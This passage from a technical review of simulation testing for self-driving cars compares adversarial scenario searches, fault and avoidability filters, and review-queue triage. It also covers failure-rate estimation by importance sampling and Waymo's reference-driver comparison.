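The two results are compatible, since many crashes may have an escape that a driver who only brakes would miss. The escape search can steer and can plan with knowledge of what the other cars will do, while the reference driver in the CARS comparison can only brake, and only after the danger has appeared. The tested planners also differed.

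The rule-based planner could not change lanes, and no setting of its parameters prevented most of the head-on crashes or crashes from behind. The more generous escape search was not tied to the lane, so it could keep such crashes, and they revealed the missing lane-change function. A filter that allowed only braking might have discarded them. Crashes from behind were also the type that most often had no escape, usually because the following car was negligent.

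During its search, AdvSim ruled out any attack that would have collided with the ego vehicle as the human drove it in the recording. STRIVE dropped this rule and instead checked afterwards whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision, filtering out scenes where it could not. Rempe and colleagues also tested a version similar to AdvSim, without the learned traffic model, on the replayed human drive. Among scenes where both methods caused a collision, the collision was avoidable in 83.5% of STRIVE's and 73.4% of the other version's. As with CARS, the filter had fewer scenes to discard when the traffic was realistic.

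Sorting by fault afterwards wasted little time in this case. A scene with ten cars took 6 to 7 minutes to optimise for the rule-based planner. If every scene took 6.5 minutes, each collision would take about 24 minutes to find, and each collision with an escape about 27, plus the time for the escape search.

### The share can double when the car slows down

*Teach-to-Crash* shows how much the filter's yield can depend on the set-up. In its method, one language model writes scenarios for two adversaries on a simulated highway, and a stronger one gives it new instructions when the collision rate or the time to collision (TTC) stops improving. The researchers compared this method with ChatScene, which turns written descriptions into scenarios, and with the genetic algorithm PAFOT. They ran each method ten times per set-up against CARLA's built-in traffic controller.

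| Ego vehicle's target speed | *Teach-to-Crash* | ChatScene | PAFOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 39.8% | 23.6% | 30.9% |
| 48 mph | 80.3% | 78.7% | 30.8% |

When TransFuser, a learned driving system, replaced the traffic controller at the higher speed setting, 84.1% of the *Teach-to-Crash* collisions passed the paper's simple avoidability test.

Part of the increase at 48 mph may come from the test, which compares the clear distance ahead with the stopping distance. Under its assumptions, the stopping distance is about 57 m at 60 mph and 37 m at 48 mph, so a clear distance of 45 m is long enough to stop in at 48 mph but not at 60 mph. But PAFOT's share didn't change, so the effect of speed also depends on the kind of crash a search produces.

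The results also varied between runs. At 60 mph, *Teach-to-Crash* found an average of 165 avoidable collisions per run, with a standard deviation of 81, so a single run would be a poor guide to how many collisions will remain after filtering.

The model that writes the scenarios receives instructions to prefer avoidable collisions, and it also receives the avoidability test results for recent collisions, so the search isn't guided by danger alone. The researchers didn't test a version without this information, so its effect is unknown.

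### Limiting danger during the search

A search can also pursue danger only up to a limit, which requires less than a full fault score. In *FREA*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries with the same learning algorithm but different objectives. One attacked the ego vehicle without limit. Another received a fixed penalty whenever the ego vehicle entered a state that a neural network classified as inescapable for any driver. The FREA adversary attacked only while an escape existed and otherwise tried to restore one, much like the later method SaFeR.

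The unlimited adversary produced the most dangerous encounters, measured by TTC and post-encroachment time. The other two were milder but still caused more near misses than ordinary traffic, and FREA produced far fewer unavoidable collisions. The study shows a trade-off between danger and avoidability. It doesn't show which adversary would give a developer the most avoidable collisions per hour of simulation, because the unlimited one might still produce the most after the unavoidable ones are filtered out.

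Ruan and colleagues argue that a search guided mainly by physical feasibility tends to converge on violent manoeuvres at the limit of what is feasible. Their method, ScenePilot, maximises the predicted risk to the tested system while keeping a feasibility score above a threshold ε, and it varies ε during training to produce a range of scenarios. Because the score adds up over a whole run, a long safe stretch could offset a moment with no escape. ScenePilot therefore also checks each step and prioritises restoring feasibility when escape is about to become impossible.

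The method raised the collision rate by 6.2 percentage points while keeping physically impossible situations rare. But its feasibility score assumes an instant reaction and the hardest possible braking, so some of the remaining crashes would be unavoidable for any human driver. A developer who cares about fault would still need to filter the results.

### When steering by fault is worth its cost

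The share of dangerous failures that remain after sorting by fault limits how much searching for fault directly can gain. If half remain, a search that finds failures at the same rate, but only at-fault ones, would find twice as many at-fault failures. The table applies this calculation to the results above. The standards for fault differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

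| Search and standard | Share that counts | Most that perfect fault steering could gain |
|---|---|---|
| CARS, city traffic, fuzzy safety model | 88.7% | 1.1 times |
| STRIVE, rule-based planner, any escape | 86.8% | 1.2 times |
| *Teach-to-Crash*, 48 mph, simple avoidability test | 80.3% | 1.2 times |
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues, steered by the collision rule, RSS | 58.6% | 1.7 times |
| *Teach-to-Crash*, 60 mph, simple avoidability test | 39.8% | 2.5 times |
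| Bezier-CAT, city traffic, fuzzy safety model | 21.1% | 4.7 times |
| STRIVE, city traffic, fuzzy safety model | 7.3% | 13.7 times |

Extra simulations can cancel out the gain. Suppose a developer has a budget of 320 runs, 60% of scenarios end in a crash, and a rerun takes as long as the original. If the developer filters afterwards and reruns only the crashes, the budget covers 200 scenarios, 120 of which end in a crash, and their 120 reruns. About 106 of those crashes count if the share is 88.7%, and about 9 if it is 7.3%.

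A score like the difference in danger needs two runs of every scenario, which leaves enough runs for 160 scenarios and, at the same crash rate, 96 crashes. Even if all 96 count, filtering does better whenever more than 80% of the crashes it finds count. If only half of the 96 count, that threshold falls to 40%.

The case for steering the search toward fault is stronger when reruns take less compute. If the reference driver needs no camera images or driving software, as in CARS, the rerun takes almost no compute, and steering is worthwhile whenever it raises the number of attributable failures per scenario. The same is true of a score that needs a rerun only after a crash.

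A developer can sort the first 50 crashes before choosing, to estimate what share are the tested vehicle's fault. If 40 are, even steering the search perfectly toward fault would gain little, so the simpler search is better. If only 5 are, the share is probably between 4% and 21%, and the search needs to change. More realistic adversaries or a minimum gap are worth trying first, because they don't tie the search to one standard of fault.

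If the fault filter rejects every crash, the search may have gone straight to the extremes. In the cut-in example, a search that spends all its runs near 2 m will produce no crashes that pass the filter, however many runs it makes. Guiding the search by avoidability is then worthwhile, provided that the score changes gradually enough for the search to follow. Labelling every trace "not at fault" would still give the search no indication of which direction to move in.

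### The missing experiment

No study has yet compared the two approaches with everything else held equal. Humeniuk and colleagues came close with Dynasto, which gave the adversary a bonus for crashes in which it broke no rules. But they compared it with an older learning method rather than the same method without the bonus. Corso and colleagues used the same RSS rules to shape the reward and to evaluate the result, so their evaluation was not independent of the reward.

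A proper comparison would use one tested system, one range of scenarios and one search algorithm, with the same total computing time including reruns. It would need four versions:

- random sampling, then the fault filter;
- steering by danger, then the filter on every trace;
- steering by danger with a limit that preserves an escape, then the filter;
- steering by a graded fault score, then the filter.

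The filter should use a standard that none of the searches optimised. Otherwise the fault search could score highest by exploiting errors in its own reference driver. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that studies in this field still lack a principled way to separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions, and they offer formal benchmarks for doing so. The filter could use one of these benchmarks as its standard.

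The main result should be the number of different failures attributable to the tested system, since counting all failures would favor a search that keeps finding the same one. The experiment should also include both a weak and a strong system. Almost any search for danger will find attributable failures in a weak system, but most of the remaining crashes in a strong one may be unavoidable, so searching for fault could help more there.

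Such an experiment is feasible. If results varied between repetitions as much as they did for *Teach-to-Crash* at 60 mph, about 16 repetitions of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 50% difference between two versions. At two and a half hours per search, the time allowed in the SimFusion cut-in experiments, four versions would take 160 hours of simulation per tested system, a third of the SimFusion total.

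## Can pass-fail outcomes decide which simulations people review?

Pass-fail outcomes are a good way to choose which finished runs people should review, though they give most searches little guidance. The main problem is false alarms. When defects are rare, most of the review queue will be harmless runs, even if the rule wrongly flags only 2% of them. People also have to check some of the runs that passed, to find defects the rule missed.

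### Why a plain verdict is enough

Pass-fail outcomes can decide which simulations people review, because a review queue only has to separate the traces worth watching from the rest. Unlike a search, it doesn't need to rank passing scenarios by how close they came to failure. The developer can therefore use hard thresholds, for example "flag any contact, and any gap under 0.5 m at more than 2 m/s".

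A pass-fail rule is easy to audit because anyone with the trace can recompute the verdict and find the condition that triggered it. This is much harder with a learned failure probability or a weighted sum of four metrics. A mistake in the rule also does less harm than a mistake in a search objective, and the developer can correct the rule and recheck the stored traces.

The rule can leave people to judge fault and realism. It flags both the 16 m and 3 m cut-ins, and a reviewer can tell that the 3 m one left no time to react. Attribution methods, such as rerunning the scenario with a reference driver, can do some of this sorting first. But a reviewer may also notice problems that no standard covers, such as a simulated pedestrian walking through a parked car.

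The choice of pass-fail rule still affects which simulations get flagged. *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* (Evans, Soffa and Elbaum, 2020) found that the same driving systems could rank very differently under the rules then in use. This is a serious problem for ranking systems but a smaller one when a person checks every flagged trace, though a narrow rule can still keep a defect from being flagged.

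### From a flagged trace to a bug report

Nuro, which develops self-driving delivery vehicles, has patented a review process of this kind. Nuro's *Collision filtering for autonomous vehicle simulations*, a US patent based on filings from December 2019, covers these steps:

1. The simulator records a collision between the simulated vehicle and some other object.
2. A filter classifies the collision as realistic or unrealistic, and sets the unrealistic ones aside.
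3. An operator can watch a reenactment and confirm or overrule the filter.
4. Triage, a slower and more detailed analysis, checks again whether the collision is realistic and looks for its cause in the software or the data.
5. If the software is the cause, the developer changes it and sends the new version to the vehicles.

A simulated collision is "realistic" here if it is likely to happen on a real road and the company would want to prevent it. Driving through exhaust fumes or sprinkler water therefore counts as unrealistic, even though it happens often. The filter can send nearly every contact with a person, a dog or a kerb to triage, and leave out contacts with birds and squirrels and collisions in which the simulated vehicle was standing still. Nuro says replayed traffic is a common source of unrealistic collisions.

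Nuro lets the filter reject a collision as unrealistic if an evasive manoeuvre by either the other road user or the ego vehicle would have prevented it. This criterion conflicts with the usual meaning of an avoidable crash. It makes sense for the other road user, because a real driver would probably have braked, but for the ego vehicle it can hide the failures that a developer needs to find. In the 16 m cut-in, quicker braking by the ego vehicle prevents the crash, so a filter that applied the criterion literally would discard it.

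The filter can also compare each new collision with a store of earlier false alarms and reject it if the two are similar enough. This saves reviewers from watching the same harmless event repeatedly. But the filter may reject a new defect that looks like an old false alarm, and nobody will correct the mistake unless someone watches the rejected traces. Reviewing a few of them regularly would limit this risk. The patent describes what such a filter may do but gives no evidence of how well one works in practice.

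A bug report should let an engineer repeat the test. It needs the scenario's parameters, the software and simulator versions, the original trace, the condition that triggered the flag, and the reviewer's opinion of what went wrong.

### How many traces people have to watch

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 simulations, of which 200 contain a real defect. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A filter catches 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. The queue then contains

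0.9 × 200 + 0.02 × 99,800 = 180 + 1,996 = 2,176 traces.

Only 180 of the traces matter, or about one in twelve. Reviewing every trace at ten minutes each takes 363 hours, roughly nine working weeks for one person. The table compares some ways to reduce the review time.

| Plan | Traces to watch | Real defects among them | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter as described | 2,176 | 180 | 363 |
| A filter that catches every defect | 2,196 | 200 | 366 |
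| A filter that wrongly flags 1% instead of 2% | 1,178 | 180 | 196 |
| The filter, followed by another one | 362 | 162 | 60 |
| The filter, then only the highest-scoring quarter | 544 | 144 | 91 |

Catching every defect barely changes the workload, while halving the false alarms nearly halves it.

The added filter in the fourth row keeps 90% of the real defects and removes 90% of the false alarms. It saves 300 hours but loses another 18 defects. It can perform this well only if its mistakes differ from those of the original filter. Two filters that use the same distances from the same simulator will probably share many false alarms. If the added filter removed only half of the false alarms, reviewers would still have 1,160 traces to watch.

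The last row assumes that a score puts 80% of the flagged defects in the top quarter of the queue. The other 36 are further down, and reviewers can get to them when they have time. That makes ranking safer than a filter that discards traces, but if the score were impact speed, reviewers would start with unavoidable crashes like the 3 m cut-in.

Grouping similar traces, as Humeniuk and colleagues did with Dynasto, can save even more time. If the 2,176 traces fell into 150 groups and reviewers watched three from each, they would watch at most 450. But they could miss a real defect if its trace was grouped with harmless ones that look similar.

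### Checking the passes

In the example, the filter passes 97,824 runs, and 20 of them contain a defect. If reviewers watch 500 of the passed runs at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the 20. They would need to watch about 13,600 for a 95% chance. Finding no defects in 500 runs is also weak reassurance, since that result would still be consistent with as many as 580 missed defects.

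Reviewing a random sample of passes is a good way to detect a broken filter. If a software update disabled a collision sensor and 5% of the passes were really failures, reviewing 60 randomly chosen passing traces would be enough to find one with 95% probability.

To find the rarer missed defects, reviewers can take more of the sample from passes close to the threshold. Suppose 12 of the 20 missed defects are among the 1,000 passes that came closest to failing. Reviewing 200 of those would find 2.4 defects on average, compared with 0.04 in 200 random passes. Some of the sample should still be random, because a car that runs a red light on an empty road may be far from failing a distance threshold.

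Some checks can be automated by rerunning scenarios in a more detailed simulator. In the SimFusion experiments, Sorokin and colleagues did this with a sample of scenarios that had passed in a fast, simplified simulator. In an emergency-braking test of Autoware Mini, 20% of the sampled passes failed in the detailed simulator, as did 16% for FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner. The rate would be lower in ordinary traffic because the search deliberately produced dangerous scenarios. Still, a sample of 50 would almost certainly have exposed error rates this high.

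### Do verdicts match human judgement?

Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, asked 50 people to rate the safety of simulated drives from 1 to 5. The participants watched on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. The tests' pass-fail verdict depended only on whether the car left its lane.

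On average, people rated the drives that passed as safer than those that failed. Obstacles made the failed drives feel much less safe but had no significant effect on how safe the passing drives felt. The researchers also give examples of passing drives that look plainly unsafe. In one, the car stayed in its lane but ignored a red light. In another, it stayed in its lane but ignored a speed bump at 50 km/h and headed for a row of posts.

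Participants also reported feeling significantly safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, even though the software still steered and some of these drives ended in a crash. How safe a drive feels is therefore an imperfect measure of risk. The study used only three test roads, so it can't show how often pass-fail verdicts differ from people's ratings across a large set of scenarios.

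An older study, *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, 2021), tested whether finer measurements could replace the simple lane rule. In the study, 63 people rated 10- to 15-second videos of a lane-keeping network and deliberately damaged copies of it. The researchers then compared the average ratings of 96 videos with 26 metrics, such as steering angle and distance from the lane centre.

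Of the 26 metrics, 25 correlated with the ratings on at least one of three tracks. That is a lenient standard, because a metric unrelated to the ratings would have about a 14% chance of meeting it. Across all the tracks together, 13 metrics correlated. Average distance from the lane centre had the strongest correlation, at −0.64. Some correlations changed direction between tracks. A larger average steering angle went with worse ratings on one track and better ratings on another, so a threshold that works on one road may fail on another.

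The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, most groups scored between 0.2 and 0.4. Reviewers who only have to decide whether a crash is a bug may agree more often than people rating driving quality. Having two people judge the same sample of traces would still show how far to trust a single reviewer.

Jahangirova and colleagues then combined metrics into pass-fail rules. They set the thresholds on one driving network and tested them on another, along with 33 damaged copies of that second network that neither crashed nor crossed a line. A seven-metric rule caught 73% of the copies with no false alarms. A two-metric rule caught all of them but raised false alarms on 7% of road sections.

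The second result is weaker than it looks, because the rule would also have rejected the undamaged network. A damaged copy counted as caught if the rule flagged it on at least one section of road, and the rule flagged the undamaged network on two of about 28 sections. The 73% result avoids this problem because the rule raised no false alarms in 28 sections, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%. In the review example, a rate of 7% would put almost 7,000 harmless traces in the queue.

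*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from the chip company NVIDIA, examined real human driving that scored low on a standard set of rules for safety, lane-keeping, progress and comfort. Annotators judged whether the driving in each of 33,577 two-second windows was reasonable in context, and they called only 15.3% of the windows failures. In a typical false alarm, a driver crossed a lane marking to get around an obstacle.

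The combined rule score, EPDMS, barely helped sort these windows. Given one reasonable window and one failure, it ranked them correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DriveJudge, a model trained to determine from the scene which rules apply, ranked them correctly 79% of the time. DriveJudge's accuracy was 84%, but labeling every window reasonable would have scored 77%.

Sun and colleagues chose windows that the rules had already marked down, so the 58% doesn't measure how well the rules work on ordinary driving. It is relevant to a review queue, which also consists of traces that a rule has flagged. A model like DriveJudge could rank that queue, but it isn't accurate enough to discard traces without anyone checking them.

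### When the same scenario passes and fails

*Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* reports that verdicts in CARLA can change between identical runs because of simulator bugs, the rendering engine and other causes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds another cause, randomness in the control software itself. If the simulator causes the variation, one crash in ten runs may reveal little about the driving software. But if the software picks its manoeuvres partly at random, the same result is a real defect that could also occur on the road.

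Repeating runs helps, but the rule for combining the results matters. Suppose a defect causes a crash in half of all runs, and a harmless scenario produces a false alarm in 2% of runs, at random.

| Flag the scenario if | Defects flagged | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A single run fails | 50% | 2% |
| Any of three runs fails | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three runs fail | 50% | 0.1% |

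Repetition removes only random false alarms. If the rule treats exhaust fumes as an obstacle, it will do so in every run.

Running every scenario three times triples the computation. Rerunning only the 2,176 flagged scenarios four more times adds less than 9% to the original computation, though it can't find defects that the original run missed. Reviewers should watch the original trace, because the crash may not happen again. The bug report should also state how often the scenario fails. If a crash occurs in one run in five, an engineer needs 14 runs without a crash after a repair to be 95% sure that the frequency has fallen.

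Simulators also disagree with one another. In their 2025 work on simulator ensembles, Sorokin and colleagues called a lane-keeping failure valid if it also occurred in other simulators. Only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were valid. An older method called digital siblings, which runs a separate search in each of two simulators and merges the results, raised the share to 65%. Their own method, MultiSim, reached 70% by running each scenario in several simulators during the search and favouring scenarios on which the simulators agree.

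Sorting afterwards produced nearly as high a share of valid failures as MultiSim. But MultiSim found more valid failures, up to 3.4 times as many on average, because the sibling searches spent much of their time on scenarios that failed in only one simulator.

Agreement between simulators is a reasonable filter when they are about equally detailed, but it works badly when one is much simpler than the other. For SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in a fast and a detailed simulator. The pass-fail outcomes matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all the matches were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, which is about 4% to 7% of those that failed in at least one. A filter that required both to fail would discard almost all of these failures, including ones that depend on realistic sensors or physics.

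According to the paper's text, the fast simulator missed real failures more often than it reported false ones, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply the opposite. Either way, the simulator's pass-fail result alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to send a trace to a reviewer.

SimFusion's classifier, which predicts whether the two verdicts will match, cut the number of detailed simulations by 31% compared with using the detailed simulator alone. Most of the extra failures seem to have come from mixing the two simulators, although the researchers credit the classifier. In their own comparison on FrenetiX, SimFusion found 44 confirmed failures per search, 22% more than when it chose the simulator at random. Random choice would therefore have found about 36, still more than twice the 16 that the detailed simulator found alone.

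### Turning repeated outcomes into a difficulty score

Repeated pass-fail results on the same scenario can also be used to rank scenarios. Farid, Schleede and colleagues (2024) did this at Zoox, a robotaxi company, in *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation*. They replayed recorded drives in simulation with different versions of the driving software and labelled each result 1 for a collision and 0 for none. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from the recording.

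If a recording led to a collision with three versions out of ten, the network sees it ten times, with three labels of 1 and seven of 0. Training minimises

−3 ln d − 7 ln(1 − d),

where d is the network's output. The minimum is at d = 0.3, the share of runs that ended in a collision. Ten yes-or-no results have become a score between 0 and 1, and the network can also estimate the score of recordings that nobody has simulated.

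The output is probably far too high to be a probability of collision, which is how the researchers treat it. Half of the training examples were collisions, but a full test of 800,000 scenarios produced only 1,300 collisions, or 0.16%. If the examples were otherwise representative, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of about 0.16%, and an output of 0.9 to about 1.4%. Correcting the output would not change the order of the scenarios, so it still works for ranking.

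Choosing the most difficult scenarios first found collisions fastest, but it left out 8% of the groups of similar scenarios entirely. Farid and colleagues therefore grouped the scenarios by similarity and difficulty, and drew from each group with a weight of

K + the group's average difficulty.

With K = 1, the hardest group is at most twice as likely to be drawn as the easiest. A larger K makes the draws more even. In a review queue, the same weighting would keep one common type of crash from taking up all the reviewers' time.

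The score describes the software versions that produced the labels. A recording that scores 0.3 may have led to collisions in the three oldest versions and none since, or to collisions that occur at random in any version. Some of the collisions were also false alarms caused by replayed traffic. A developer should therefore store the results separately for each version.

With the results stored that way, reviewers may want to start with the easy scenarios that failed. If the latest version collides in a scenario that ten earlier versions handled safely, that suggests the latest change broke something, whereas a collision in a scenario that has always been difficult is more likely to be a known problem.

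## Does the right objective change when results must support a failure rate or a regulatory approval?

The right objective changes when results must support a failure rate, because the estimate has to account for how common each scenario is in traffic. A search that only has to find failures can ignore this. For approval, the newest UN rules use a competent human driver as the benchmark and let the manufacturer choose how to show that the system meets it.

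### Three tasks in one cut-in

Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish three tasks in their survey, and each has a different answer for the cut-in. The tested system crashes at any gap below 17.3 m, and gaps in ordinary traffic again average 40 m with a standard deviation of 10 m.

| Task | Answer | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure | a crash at any gap, even 3 m | danger |
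| Find the most likely failure | a crash just below 17.3 m | danger, with a penalty for unusual behaviour |
| Estimate the failure rate | 1.2% of cut-ins | chance of failure, multiplied by how common the scenario is |

Gaps just below 17.3 m are about 70 times as common as gaps near 3 m, so the second task gives a developer a more realistic crash to study. But that one crash doesn't give the failure rate, which counts all crashes. A system with many different rare failures can crash more often than one with a single common failure.

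*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the crash rate as the average, over natural traffic, of an indicator that equals 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Testers therefore need to record only whether each run ended in a crash. A safety metric can help them decide which scenarios to sample, but it isn't part of the rate's definition.

The number of crashes found by an adversarial search depends on the search, so it is not a crash rate. In the PAFOT experiments, the same traffic controller crashed more than three times as often under one method as under random testing. The crash rate under random testing also depends on the ranges the developer chose. Drawing the cut-in gap uniformly from 1 to 60 m leads to crashes in 28% of tests, more than 20 times the rate in ordinary traffic.

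### Turning a count into a rate

Importance sampling corrects the count by giving each crash a weight. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic and q(x) is the probability that the search picks it, then after n runs

estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all crashes.

Suppose there are only three possible gaps, and the search runs 100 scenarios.

| Gap | Share in traffic, p | Share in search, q | Weight, p/q | Runs | Crashes |
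|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.2% | 40% | 0.005 | 40 | 40 |
| 16 m | 0.8% | 40% | 0.02 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 m | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 20 | 0 |

The search crashes the car in 80 of 100 runs, but the estimated crash rate is (40 × 0.005 + 40 × 0.02)/100 = 1%, which is correct because the two shorter gaps make up 1% of traffic. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate, a developer needs about 70 runs from this search, compared with about 9,900 drawn from ordinary traffic.

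The ideal search would pick the 16 m gap 80% of the time and the 10 m gap 20% of the time. Every run would then end in a crash with a weight of 0.01, and the estimate would be exact. So a search meant to estimate a failure rate should favour common crashes, whatever their severity. Developers don't know the ideal percentages in advance, because calculating them requires the failure rate they are trying to estimate.

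The correction has two requirements that many searches don't meet. First, q(x) must be known. A genetic algorithm rarely provides it, so its crashes usually can't be reweighted afterwards. Second, the search must have some chance of trying every scenario that could fail. Suppose a fault also makes one in 1,000 of the 30 m cut-ins end in a crash. A search that never tries 30 m would miss 9% of the true rate. The search in the table would probably miss the fault too, because it has only 20 runs at 30 m, and a single such crash would raise its estimate from 1% to 6%. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) identifies this kind of instability as the weakness of importance sampling when the number of tests is strictly limited.

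### Traffic that turns dangerous at critical moments

Real traffic has many cars, each making a decision at every time step, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If a search altered 100 decisions and each ratio was equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, a typical run would have a weight of less than a millionth, and the estimate would depend on a few runs with enormous weights.

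The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), developed by a group that includes Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, avoids this by altering very little. As *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) explains, NADE changes only the critical variables and leaves the rest as they are in natural traffic, where their ratio is 1. The most recent description comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. At each time step, the program does the following:

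1. For every nearby car, it takes the probability of each possible action from a model of recorded traffic.
2. It multiplies that probability by the estimated chance that the action leads to a crash. A model of human driving stands in for the tested system here.
3. It adds up these products for each car. The car with the highest total becomes the adversary, and if every total is zero, all the cars drive naturally.
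4. It draws the adversary's action from a mixture of its natural behaviour and the dangerous actions, in proportion to the products from step 2.
5. It multiplies the weight of the run by the action's natural probability divided by the probability it used.

Suppose a driver would naturally cut in once in 1,000 such moments, and only a cut-in could cause a crash. With an equal mixture, the adversary cuts in 50.05% of the time, and the run's weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. If it stays in its lane, the weight is multiplied by 2. The natural half of the mixture keeps every ordinary action possible and prevents any single step from more than doubling the weight. A poor guess in step 2 then makes the estimate slower to settle but doesn't bias it. (The printed formula omits the natural half and multiplies the dangerous half by 3,000, which can't produce a probability, so the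 verbal description is probably the right one.)

The accuracy of the estimate still depends on the accuracy of the traffic model. Recordings contain too few serious mistakes to learn from, so Liu and colleagues add them. Each simulated car sometimes ignores one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, and they adjust how often this happens until the mix of crash types matches accident statistics. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that the simulated traffic produces realistic crash rates and crash types. Because the model is tuned to achieve that match, the result is weaker evidence than agreement with data not used in the tuning would be.

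A failure rate also reflects how often the tested system gets into danger, which tests of single conflicts miss. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots. It may react perfectly to each cut-in and still crash more often because it provokes more cut-ins.

The same weights can be used to estimate the rate of crashes attributable to the vehicle. A driver with a 0.75 s reaction time would avoid the 16 m crash in the table but not the 10 m one. Counting only the crashes this driver would have avoided gives an attributable failure rate of 0.8%.

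### Crashes that other drivers start

If developers counted only crashes for which the tested system was legally to blame, a system that never braked for other people's mistakes could get an excellent result. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the robotaxi operator Waymo argued that an automated system should, within reason, be able to avoid crashes caused by other road users or make them less severe. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) cites collisions caused by other drivers as a reminder that an automated system's ability to avoid crashes is limited while it shares the road with them.

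*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests this ability. Every scenario begins with a surprising action by another road user, such as a car running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The tested system faces the same scenario as a reference driver called NIEON, which is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict, a standard no real driver meets all the time. The program simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and gives the reference driver the best of the three outcomes, although a person would have to choose without knowing the results.

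The system passes if, within each group of similar scenarios, it has no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver. An event counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted probability of serious injury exceeds 5% for collisions between vehicles or 1.5% for child pedestrians. The reference driver also reacts faster in pedestrian and cyclist scenarios, which makes the comparison stricter there.

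Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Nearly half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The system met both criteria, but Kusano and colleagues don't give the number of collisions on either side, so the margin is unknown. The result is also specific to the 2022 software.

Some of the supporting checks are more informative. The researchers repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score rarely changed by more than 1.5%. They also reviewed 419 collisions from simulations of what would have happened in road testing if a safety driver had not taken over. A quarter of these were of a kind missing from the scenario collection, and many of those involved cars leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways. The collection covered most of what the cars met on the road,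 but a system could have passed the whole test without being tested on the missing kinds of collision.

Another gap is that the pass criterion compares only totals. Suppose the reference driver crashes in 50 of 1,000 scenarios, and the tested system crashes in a different 50. The system passes despite 50 crashes that an attentive driver would have avoided. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require a better result in every scenario, partly because their reference driver always gets its best outcome. Reviewers could still examine those 50 crashes first.

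### Why avoidability works better than blame

Defenders of a fault criterion reply that an unavoidable crash gives no information about the tested system. Kusano and colleagues accept this point in Waymo's design. They avoid filling the test with scenarios that are trivial or hopeless for the reference driver, since the tested system would get the same result. To check the mix of scenarios, they vary the reference driver's reaction time and test whether its failure rate changes significantly within each group of scenarios. If it doesn't, they add scenarios to that group.

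Li and colleagues, who tested eight open-source driving systems, describe the two errors that such a check guards against: false rejection of a sound system when the scenario is impossible, and false acceptance when the scenario is too easy. For example, if a car can safely pass a green light without changing speed, passing it doesn't show whether the car took the light into account.

Counting only avoidable crashes addresses both the objection and the reply. If the law blames any driver who cuts in too close, a search based on legal blame excludes both the 16 m and the 3 m crash, even though the 16 m crash reveals a slow reaction. Counting every collision would include both. Counting only avoidable crashes keeps the 16 m crash and drops the 3 m one. The search still needs rules of conduct as well, for cases such as running a red light.

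The reply doesn't hold for crashes that the reference driver can make less severe but not avoid. In a cut-in at 10 m, the driver with the 0.75 s reaction time hits the other car at 4 m/s. The tested system hits it at 8 m/s because it hasn't begun to brake. Since both collide, a yes-or-no test of avoidability wouldn't count the crash against the tested system, even though its crash is worse. A comparison of severity, like Waymo's count of serious-injury events, can show the difference.

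### Comparing systems when the adversary adapts

Crash counts are a poor basis for ranking systems when the adversary adapts to each system. Suppose system A is the one in the cut-in example. System B's reaction time of 0.5 s would limit its crashes to gaps below 9.3 m, but a tracking fault also makes it crash at gaps between 43 and 47 m.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Search that settles near 2 m | almost 100% | almost 100% |
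| Gaps drawn evenly from 1 to 60 m | 28% | 21% |
| Ordinary traffic | 1.2% | 14% |

In ordinary traffic, system B crashes about 12 times as often as system A. The adaptive search shows no difference between them, and sampling scenarios evenly wrongly ranks B as safer.

*On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every conceivable system is equally likely, all searches that draw from the same set of scenarios with different probabilities need the same number of runs on average. In practice, most driving systems crash more often at shorter gaps, which is why searches steered by danger usually beat random sampling. The proof shows that this advantage comes from an assumption about the system, which may hold for one system but not another.

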